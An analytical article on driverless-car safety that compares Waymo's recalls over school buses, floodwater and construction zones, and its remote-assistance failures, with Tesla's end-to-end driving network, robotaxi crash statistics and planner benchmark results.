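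Dangerous behaviour may also cause no crash. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", after three drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The DMV judged how the cars handled particular situations, as NHTSA does when companies recall software, and Waymo's record on city streets was not relevant to that judgement.

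The average also doesn't show which design is best. Other companies publish too little mileage for a comparison, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the industry has no common standard for safety claims. William Riggs, who studies driverless cars at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that there is not yet enough data to say that one type of self-driving technology is safer than the others.

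Waymo could supply much of the missing evidence from its own logs. For each function, it could report how often the situation arises and how often the planner's trajectory would have been dangerous. It could then replay those cases in simulation with the AI-based checker, with written rules alone and with no checker, as SafetyNet did on a small scale. If the AI-based checker caught more dangerous trajectories than written rules without causing more needless stops, that would be a good reason to give a learned component final authority.

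## Three Waymo recalls: school buses, floodwater and closed lanes

Three recalls of Waymo's software show that a fleet with a low crash rate can still handle particular situations badly. Cars that had stopped for school buses drove on too early, a car slowed for floodwater and then drove into it, and cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so none had to go back to a dealer. The company filed a report with NHTSA and changed its software or its operations.

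A car can behave this way because its software does not detect or recognise something important, such as a bus's flashing lights, or because the software detects the lights but gives more weight to something else, such as not holding up traffic. Engineers may be able to correct the weighting with a written rule, but a failure of perception usually calls for better sensors, more training data or tighter operating limits.

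### Moving out of the way of a school bus

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from the driver's side while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped, because a child hidden in front of the bus may step out before a driver can react.

Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars yielding to a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

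These cars had detected the bus, since they were stopping for it. They wrongly predicted what it was about to do, but the error mattered only because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying put. The features for priority vehicles had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, until an update to a different function exposed the bad ranking.

As a remedy, Waymo changed the software so that it no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with active signals. This is a better repair than correcting the prediction alone, because the car should stay stopped even if the software makes another bad prediction. Waymo has not explained why its separate checker, which is supposed to test trajectories against traffic law, did not stop the cars.

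### Slowing for water of unknown depth

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be impassable, but the car continued at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads.

This was mainly a failure to rank, because the software detected the danger but responded too weakly. Limited perception also contributed. Cameras and lidar detect the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath it, so the car could not measure the water's depth.

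If a driverless car slows down for floodwater and still can't tell how deep it is, it has to stop before the edge. Slowing down to gather more data is often a good response to uncertainty, but a closer view of floodwater may not reveal its depth. Stopping from 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) with gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared takes 17.9²/(2 × 3) = 53 metres. If the car detects the water from farther away than that, it can stop without braking hard in front of the driver behind.

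A rule to stop for any water that might be impassable would be easy to write, but it would also stop the car for many harmless puddles, and a stopped car on a fast road is a hazard. Waymo has not explained why the software kept driving, but a preference for keeping traffic moving on fast roads is a plausible reason.

### Driving between the cones

The freeway recall involved both kinds of failure. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix failed to perceive ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible causes for the May events, which may both apply: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it did not recognise the construction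 zone.

Because of the "and/or", we can't tell how many of the seven cars recognised the zone and went in anyway. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger whose Waymo drove through a construction zone that month said that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up. His account shows that a person could recognise the zone, but not whether the software did. Waymo could probably find out from its logs, because its model produces a readable description of the scene. If the description marked the lane as closed, the car perceived the closure but ranked its options badly, whereas an open lane in the description would mean that it missed the closure.

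Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, which is useful because the software doesn't have to confirm the zone first.

### The school bus rule as a written condition

Engineers can write the school bus rule as an explicit condition:

*If a school bus is stopped, and its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is not fully retracted, and the planned trajectory would pass it on an undivided road, stay stopped. Move only after the lights have been off and the arm retracted for two seconds.*

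The two-second figure is illustrative. The wording about the arm follows NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), in which the regulator asked Waymo about cars passing a bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing, and about cars passing at any time with the arm extended. A rule that applied only once the arm was fully out would miss cars passing a bus that was preparing to load.

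| Input to the rule | Where it comes from | Learned perception needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a school bus? | Camera images, perhaps with lidar | Yes |
| Has it stopped? | Radar or lidar measurements | Little, once the car is tracking the bus |
| Are its red lights flashing? | Several camera images in a row | Yes |
| Is the stop arm fully retracted? | Camera images, perhaps with lidar | Yes |
| Is the road divided? | Stored map | No, if the map is right |
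| Would the trajectory pass the bus? | Geometry | No, once the bus's position is known |

The rule has six yes-or-no inputs, so engineers can check its output for all 64 combinations. They can also confirm that the output doesn't depend on what the bus driver intends to do or on whether anyone is waiting behind the car. The decision therefore passes the specification test, but three of its inputs do not.

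The two-second wait protects against brief perception errors. Suppose the software examines ten images a second and misses active signals in 1% of them, with each miss independent of the others. During a 30-second stop it examines 300 images, so a car that could leave after one miss would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of leaving early. Under the two-second rule it would need 20 misses in a row, which would almost never happen. But low sun could hide the lights in every image, and then waiting two seconds wouldn't help.

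The bus may also block a car's view of its signals. In the incident that led NHTSA to open its investigation, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus. A car in that position needs to recognise the bus from its shape and treat the signals as active until it can see that they are off.

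The rule also needs a fixed place in the order of priority. Many planners instead add up penalties and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. Suppose passing a bus adds 50 points and blocking another vehicle adds 2 points a second. After 25 seconds of blocking, driving past the bus has the lower total. With a fixed order of priority, the planner uses a lower rule only to choose among the trajectories that the higher rules allow, so no amount of delay can outweigh the children's safety. Waymo has not published how its software combines its priorities, so the software may have ranked them wrongly in some other way.

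### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided 35 mph road in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes what followed. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by on the Waymo's side of the road, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

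Changing the ranking could not have prevented this, because a rule to stay stopped for active signals has no effect once the software treats the signals as inactive. The agent's wrong answer replaced an input that normally comes from learned perception.

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes remote assistance as advice that the car may reject. The software remains in control and should refuse an unsafe path. That works well when an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist on it. It works less well when the car asks a factual question because its own perception is uncertain, since it may then have no good grounds for rejecting the answer.

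The agent is also only partly independent of the car, because both the agent and the software rely on the car's cameras. If the cameras give a poor view of the bus, both are affected. By McNamara's account, a typical exchange also lasts only seconds before the agent returns to a pool to take requests from other cars. In Austin, a few more seconds of looking might have been enough.

People outside Waymo don't know how often its agents give wrong answers. Markey had asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo declined to list them in the letter, calling the information confidential. McNamara says that an agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to work. This may reduce repeat mistakes by the same agent, but it happens only after a first mistake, which could already have harmed a child.

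A better design would require stronger evidence to release the car than to hold it. One agent's "Yes" could hold the car, but a "No" could release it only if the software also found no active signals or a second agent agreed after looking separately. If the software had mistaken another vehicle for a school bus, the extra check would briefly delay the car. The two agents might still rely on the same bad camera view, so their errors would not be fully independent.

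The Waymo did no worse than the five human drivers who passed the same bus, but they were breaking the law too, so they are a poor standard.

### Did the software fix work?

Waymo installed the school bus update between 5 and 17 November 2025, but violations continued. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the city's school district recorded more on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total since August to 24. The NTSB is also examining a violation on 14 January, on a route for children with special needs, and Audacy reports another on 25 March.

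In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A parking-lot test can show whether a car recognises different lights and stop arms, but it lacks the traffic, sun angles and side streets that make the real task hard.

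On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. Austin alone had counted 19 incidents by about that date, so at least as many probably came afterwards. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

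The statement is good evidence of improvement, with some limits. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, and they recorded 19 violations between August and November 2025. If they record none in the same months of 2026, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But school buses hardly run in summer, so Waymo's cars have encountered far fewer of them since March than the length of that period suggests. Outside Austin, a citation often depends on a witness, so violations can go unrecorded. The improvement may also have come from later changes rather than the remedy NHTSA is investigating.

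Some of the early violations probably had a different cause from the one in the recall, because Waymo linked only 12 citations to the bad ranking, fewer than the 19 incidents in Austin. Correctly fixing the ranking would not have prevented violations with other causes. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not published a finding on the remedy, and the NTSB had not published its final report.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars were worse than people at this task. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. Koopman's estimate would fit if Waymo did about 0.03% of the driving near those buses, but nobody has published that share. An Austin police official said that about 98% of those who received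 one violation in the autumn did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its violations were spread over many cars. Still, one software update reaches all of them, so Waymo had a better chance than separate drivers to learn from the first mistake.

### Changing priorities or limiting where cars drive

Waymo used two remedies in these recalls, new software and tighter operating limits, and it imposed the limits much faster. After the flood, it restricted driving the same day at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood. After the Bay Area incidents, it restricted freeway driving the next day. The new freeway software began to reach the cars four weeks later. Waymo released the school bus update ahead of its normal schedule, but the update reached the last car eight weeks after the first known incident.

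A limit is quicker than a software repair because engineers don't need to know why the car failed. On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify the causes. A limit also depends on simpler inputs, such as a map, a clock and a weather forecast, and is unlikely to disturb other parts of the driving. The software update of August 2025, by contrast, changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users and made them pass school buses.

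But a limit works only if it covers the dangerous places. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas about a month after the flood, because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. The first limits were evidently too narrow. Forecasts estimate the risk of rain across a district, but a flood may fill one underpass and leave the next street dry.

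A company must also decide when to lift a limit. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and relaxed the restriction after improving how its cars handled planned closures, but in May seven cars drove between the cones. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June with new software. The incidents that led to California's freeway ban followed on 5 and 6 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the California DMV will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. Waymo therefore no longer decides alone when to lift the limit in California, which seems right after two of its repairs proved insufficient.

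Stopping freeway rides has considerable drawbacks. Waymo stopped them outside California too, and had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways can change a taxi's routes, the length of rides and their price compared with Uber or Lyft. A 15-mile trip takes 15 minutes at 60 mph but 45 minutes on city streets at an average of 20 mph. Some passengers will drive themselves instead. If they crash more often than Waymo would have on the same trips, the extra crashes offset some of the harm that the pause prevents.

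On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district's lawyer demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until its cars could obey the law. By then the district had counted five violations since Waymo reported that the update was in place, though the rollout had finished only on 17 November. On 24 November NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo disagreed with the district and kept driving.

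The proposed hours total 8 hours and 10 minutes, about a third of the day, and include both rush hours. They would have kept the car off East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on 12 January. Waymo could point to its low rate of injuries to pedestrians, and nobody had been hurt. But Koopman describes cheaper options that the company apparently did not take, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online tracking apps to avoid buses. Once violations had continued after the update, a narrow limit like this would have been justified to protect children while Waymo looked for the remaining causes.

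### When obeying a rule is dangerous

Absolute rules, such as never entering a closed lane, are a poor response to these recalls because breaking them can prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling on a freeway at 29 metres per second (65 mph) when a lorry drops its load 45 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 29²/14 = 60 metres to stop, so it would hit the load at √(29² − 2 × 7 × 45) = 14.5 metres per second (32 mph). If traffic blocks one side and the coned-off lane on the other is empty, the car should swerve between the cones.

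Avoiding another hazard is therefore sometimes more important than staying out of a construction zone, but the car should enter a closed lane only if a serious collision is otherwise unavoidable and the lane is clear of people. Checking for people requires learned perception, and a car that has failed to recognise the construction zone may also fail to recognise a worker in it. Mobileye's fifth rule sets a similar condition, since it requires a car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another.

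Exceptions can also be too broad. It is sensible for a car to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, because an ambulance may need to get through, but Waymo's software applied this aim to a stopped school bus, when the car should have stayed where it was. A safer order would put avoiding an imminent collision first, staying stopped for the bus second and avoiding delay to other vehicles third. An ambulance would then have to wait if the car could not make room without passing the bus. Engineers and lawmakers may reasonably want an exception for that case, but they should write it explicitly rather than rely on a general preference for keeping traffic moving.

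A car that waits for human confirmation can obstruct traffic, as happened during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote assistance for confirmation and wait for an answer before crossing. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

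During the outage, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point. Waymo later reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide. If each request took ten seconds of an agent's attention, all 70 could answer only seven requests a second, even if they did nothing else. If all 829 cars were in the area at once, and each met a dark signal and requested help after every minute of driving, each would wait nearly a minute at every junction. The power cut was a common-cause failure for remote assistance because it made hundreds of cars need the same few people at once.

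Waymo's logs show 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 p.m., though ordinary congestion caused some of them. Emergency workers had to move two Waymo cars. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from its cars and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer requests.

A rule that makes a car wait for a person's answer therefore needs a second rule for when nobody answers. After a collision, the car should stay still, because someone may be underneath it. At a dark traffic light, it should treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross once it detects that the way is clear, because waiting there may hold up a fire engine.

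## Tesla's approach: one trained network from cameras to steering

Tesla trains a neural network on video of people driving, and the network learns from the examples when to stop, wait or pass. Tesla does this to avoid writing rules like the one for school buses. It calls the software Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to the release notes for version 12, which reached owners in early 2024, a single end-to-end network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code. Car owners get FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road throughout and is responsible for the car. Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version with nobody in the driver's seat.

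### The case for a single network

Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, gave the reasons for this design in a talk and a post on X in October 2025. In one of his examples, a car comes to a large puddle on a two-lane road and can either drive through it or go round it in the oncoming lane. Engineers would need a rule for weighing the size of the puddle against how far the car can see and whether anyone is coming, and more rules for a fallen branch or a dead animal. Elluswamy argues that a network can learn such judgements from examples more easily than engineers can write them down.

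Another of his examples concerns the boundary between perception and planning. If chickens are crossing the road, the car should wait for them, but if geese have settled on it, the car should go round. A perception system that passes on only each object's type, position and speed might describe both groups as slow-moving birds, and the planner could not then tell which to wait for. Engineers could add a field for what an animal seems to want, but they would first have to realise it matters. A network trained as a whole can use anything in the images that improves its driving.

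Wayve, a London company that also builds end-to-end systems, made a similar case in *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (Hawke, Badrinarayanan and Kendall, 2021), arguing that the industry's designs were based on decisions made a decade earlier, before machine learning had advanced so far. NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, also says in its safety report that end-to-end driving avoids overcomplicated pipelines.

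Tesla also has a great deal of data. It says its manually driven American fleet has over three million cars, which cover more than 30 billion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles an hour, these cars together take about ten seconds to drive 300 hours, the amount of driving used to train SafetyNet's planner. SafetyNet's engineers gained little from doubling their ordinary driving data, so the main benefit of a large fleet is probably that it encounters more rare events. Something that happens once in 100 million miles happens to these cars about 300 times a year.

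These are good arguments for a learned planner, but weaker ones against a checker like SafetyNet's, which can reject a trajectory whatever produced it.

### What else can brake the car

Unlike Waymo, Tesla has not published an account of a separate layer that can reject the network's decisions. Its cars show the driver a picture of nearby vehicles and lanes, so some part of the software produces a readable description of the scene. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, suggest that the network has two outputs, one for control and one for this description, and that the second makes training easier. A network trained only on steering learns little from a tractor at the roadside, because the tractor rarely affects how the car should drive. If the network must also label the tractor, it learns to recognise tractors before it meets one in its own lane.

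Elluswamy confirms that Tesla's network can produce readable outputs, including a 3D model of the surroundings. Software could check the car's trajectory against that model, but it is unclear whether any software does this and can overrule the network.

The cars Tesla sells to the public also have automatic emergency braking. Tesla has not explained in detail how this feature interacts with FSD, or whether it uses separate software. According to the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), Tesla's cars detect hazards with cameras alone, so even separate software would rely on the same kind of sensor. Low sun could therefore prevent both the network and the emergency braking from detecting a hazard. Based on the public evidence, the network is the top decision level for steering, and it may be for braking too.

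Written rules still influence the network through its training data. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has described removing clips of this so that the network would not copy it. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object that this moves handwritten code from the car to the preparation of data, where mistakes may be harder to find. Filtering the data also gives weaker assurance than a rule in the car, because it makes rolling through a stop sign less likely but cannot forbid it.

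### Driverless taxis in Texas and Florida

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that by November Tesla offered 24-hour rides in Austin, San Antonio, Houston, Fort Worth, Dallas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a human supervisor. Some of the cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercabs began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

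Tesla does not disclose how many robotaxis it operates. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* (2026) counted 1,556 on the Texas state register on 25 November, more than twice as many as on 9 October. A week before the November count, the register listed 1,321 Waymos. But a registered car may not be carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out.

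Tesla's driverless fleet has driven far fewer miles than Waymo's. Its total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to one million by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). By 18 October it had reached 3.1 million miles, about two thirds of them in Austin.

Tesla also lets remote staff drive the cars, which Waymo says it has not done outside training. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) describes a robotaxi in Dallas that stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. A remote operator took over and drove it into the SUV at 0.4 miles an hour. Other operators hit a dumpster, a tree stump, a metal fence at 8 miles an hour and a construction barrier at 9. In most of these crashes the car had got stuck first, so Tesla gives final authority in some of the hardest situations to a person with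 a video link. Tesla doesn't publish how often remote operators take over.

### What Tesla's zeros show

In October Tesla published a safety report on its driverless miles. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the main results and Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance. The last column shows how likely a count of zero would be if the robotaxis were only as safe as those drivers.

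| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Tesla's count | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |

Taken at face value, the injury figure is strong evidence of an injury rate at least two thirds below that of human drivers, by the rule of three. The figure for pedestrians and cyclists is almost no evidence, because human drivers would probably have hit nobody either. Deaths are rarer still, so 3.1 million miles is too few to draw useful conclusions about them.

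But Tesla's injury count is narrower than Waymo's, which includes injuries in crashes that other drivers caused. Tesla includes a collision only if the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded case, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to hospital.

Another case is harder to reconcile with a count of zero. In September, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour with two riders aboard, and one of them later reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the incident as a minor injury with hospitalisation, based on Tesla's own report to NHTSA. If it counts as the first injury, the evidence supports a rate only about 48% below the human one. The record is so short that a single event can change the estimate substantially.

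NHTSA's data contain 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 without a safety monitor and 19 with one, according to Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). The median speed before impact was 1 mile an hour, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), and none of the crashes happened on a highway.

Tesla's driverless cars had nine reported crashes in August, when they drove at most about 620,000 miles, and six in September, when they drove nearly a million. The crash rate per mile therefore fell by more than half, though with so few crashes this could be chance, and late reports could still raise September's count. These latest months don't clearly support the argument by Motorhead, a critic of the company, that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven.

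### Why supervised miles are different

Tesla has far more data from cars with a person at the wheel. In November 2025 it reported that owners using FSD (Supervised) in North America drove about 5 million miles for each major collision (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). This figure measures the combined performance of the software and the driver.

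Suppose one system would crash every 20,000 miles if left alone, and its drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. Another would crash every 200,000 miles, and its drivers, who have grown less attentive, prevent 90%. Both crash once every 2 million miles under supervision, but without drivers the first is ten times as dangerous. Readers can't tell the two apart from their supervised crash records unless the company also publishes how often drivers stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

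Interventions are much more common than crashes. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cited owner reports of about 300 miles per critical intervention for a spring 2024 version of FSD. Many of those cases would not have ended in a crash even if the driver had done nothing, and the software has improved a lot since then, but the figure suggests how much that version depended on its drivers.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or before a difficult junction, those riskier miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer. Tesla considers its comparison with manually driven Teslas the most valid because the cars and the data collection are the same, but this comparison doesn't correct for when drivers use FSD. To compare FSD with the average American car, Tesla also has to estimate how crashes divide between highways and other roads, because government data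 don't show this. It uses the split among its own manually driven cars and acknowledges that such assumptions may bias the result in either direction.

Critics have misread supervised miles too. In February, Fortune (2026) compared 14 crashes in about 800,000 robotaxi miles in Austin with the national rate of about one per 500,000 miles, and concluded that robotaxis crashed eight times as often as people. But robotaxi companies must report bumps at walking pace that most drivers would never report. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026) noted an opposite bias, since safety monitors could press a stop button and nobody knows how many crashes they prevented. Both errors are large but of unknown size, so the comparison shows very little.

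### Red lights, fog and school zones

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD breaking traffic laws, covering about 2.9 million cars (NHTSA, 2025). It had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes or went straight from turn-only lanes.

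Some of the cars had stopped fully at the red light and then moved off. If such a car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it travels just over 2 metres before the driver brakes, and then stops in less than another metre. An attentive driver can usually correct this mistake. But a car that swings into an oncoming lane at 15 metres per second travels more than 22 metres in those 1.5 seconds. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to supervise it.

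In a follow-up letter, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, including how the software had classified the traffic signals and what it planned to do. The answers could show whether a car mistook a red light for green or, like the Waymos at school buses, recognised the signal and drove on anyway. Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem there, but that does not show whether the network has learned to handle similar junctions.

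Another investigation concerns Tesla's reliance on cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and dust to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The inquiry covers 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal. It found that the software had failed to warn drivers promptly when the cameras could not pick out hazards. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

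Two inquiries concern the robotaxis themselves. NHTSA (2026) is reviewing a petition that alleges speeding in active school zones but cites no crashes. The agency must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to investigate. In September, NHTSA (2026) began auditing how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, several of which assume that a car has manual controls.

NHTSA can see the full reports on Tesla's most serious crashes, but outside engineers can't learn much from the redacted versions. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reported that two Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live lanes when the fatal collisions happened, and that Tesla had redacted the reasons. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found more redacted records in November. Some of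 these cars may have been using Autopilot, an older and simpler system, so the crashes aren't necessarily evidence about the end-to-end network.

### Learned and written planners on the same test

Simulation can directly compare how well learned and hand-written planners drive, which crash records can't do because the cars differ in too many other ways. The benchmark nuPlan, from the driverless-car company Motional, tests competing planners on the same recorded city scenes and scores them from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, making progress, obeying speed limits and driving comfortably.

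In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory and the researchers measure how closely it matches what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's trajectory, so small errors can build up. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the two tests gave almost opposite results. A simple learned planner had the best open-loop score, 86, but scored 50 to 54 in closed loop. The paper's rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 42 in open loop and 92 to 93 in closed loop.

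PDM-Closed follows the centre of the lane and compares 15 trajectories, which combine five target speeds with three sideways positions. It assumes other road users will keep their speed and direction, simulates each trajectory for a few seconds, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

Learned planners nearly caught up in 2025. The Diffusion Planner learns from human driving and generates a trajectory by gradually refining random noise, much as image generators produce pictures. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding a planner for progress along its route and penalising it for violations. The table gives closed-loop scores on the same scenes. In one version of the test, other road users repeat their recorded movements, and in the other they react to the car.

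| Planner | Type | Traffic repeats the recording | Traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN (2023) | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Written rules | 93 | 92 |
| Diffusion Planner (2025) | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| CaRL (2025) | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement (2025) | Both | 94.3 | 92.9 |

On a harder set of scenes with recorded traffic, the Diffusion Planner scored 76 and PDM-Closed 65, but PDM-Closed still scored higher when the traffic reacted. The large gap in 2023 therefore came mostly from how researchers trained planners at the time. The best result in the table comes from a learned planner whose proposals go through written rules, which is evidence for combining the two methods rather than using either alone.

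These scores don't settle the argument about Tesla, because nuPlan gives every planner an accurate list of objects and so cannot test the claim that such lists discard useful information. The scenes in the table also add up to less than five hours of driving, far too little to reveal a mistake that happens once in 10,000 hours.

### Objections from two competitors

Waymo has tried end-to-end systems and rejected them in their pure form. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He argues that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car can't retry after a mistake. He also considers cameras alone insufficient, because Waymo's models perceived their surroundings far better when they also used lidar and radar.

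Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because newer rivals would have to spend more if regulators required the sensors, maps and checks that Waymo already has. Waymo also has not published the tests behind Thirumalai's statement. Its own planner is learned too, so its dispute with Tesla is mainly about separate checks and sensors. The earlier experiments support Waymo's position on checks, since rule-based checkers prevented many collisions by learned planners. Tesla's defenders justify its choice of sensors by saying that people drive by sight alone. But people can slow down when they can't see, and NHTSA's fog investigation concerns cars that may not have detected how poor their cameras' view was.

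Mobileye, the other competitor, doubts that a company can remove rare failures just by collecting more data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a car that fails once in a million hours because of 1,000 rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any given hour. To fail only once in 10 million hours, the car has to learn to handle 900 of them. They estimate that this would take about three years, because a million cars each driving an hour a day would meet one of these situations a day.

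Their estimate is too low on their own assumptions, because the remaining situations become harder to find. When 500 are left, the fleet meets a new one every two days, and when 101 are left, about every ten days. The waiting times add up to about 2,300 days, or more than six years. The example also assumes that each repair works and causes no new failure. Waymo's school bus update shows that this assumption is optimistic.

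Tesla's best counterargument is the size of its fleet, since ten million hours of driving a day would cut the time to about 230 days. Developers can also simulate variations of a rare situation instead of waiting for it to happen again. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how rare failures are distributed, so their example shows only that the data approach could be slow.

They also argue that a network should not have to learn what engineers can calculate, just as a chatbot does better using a calculator for long multiplication. This is a stronger argument for the functions that pass the specification test. A car's stopping distance follows from its speed and its brakes, and more human driving data would not make the formula more accurate.

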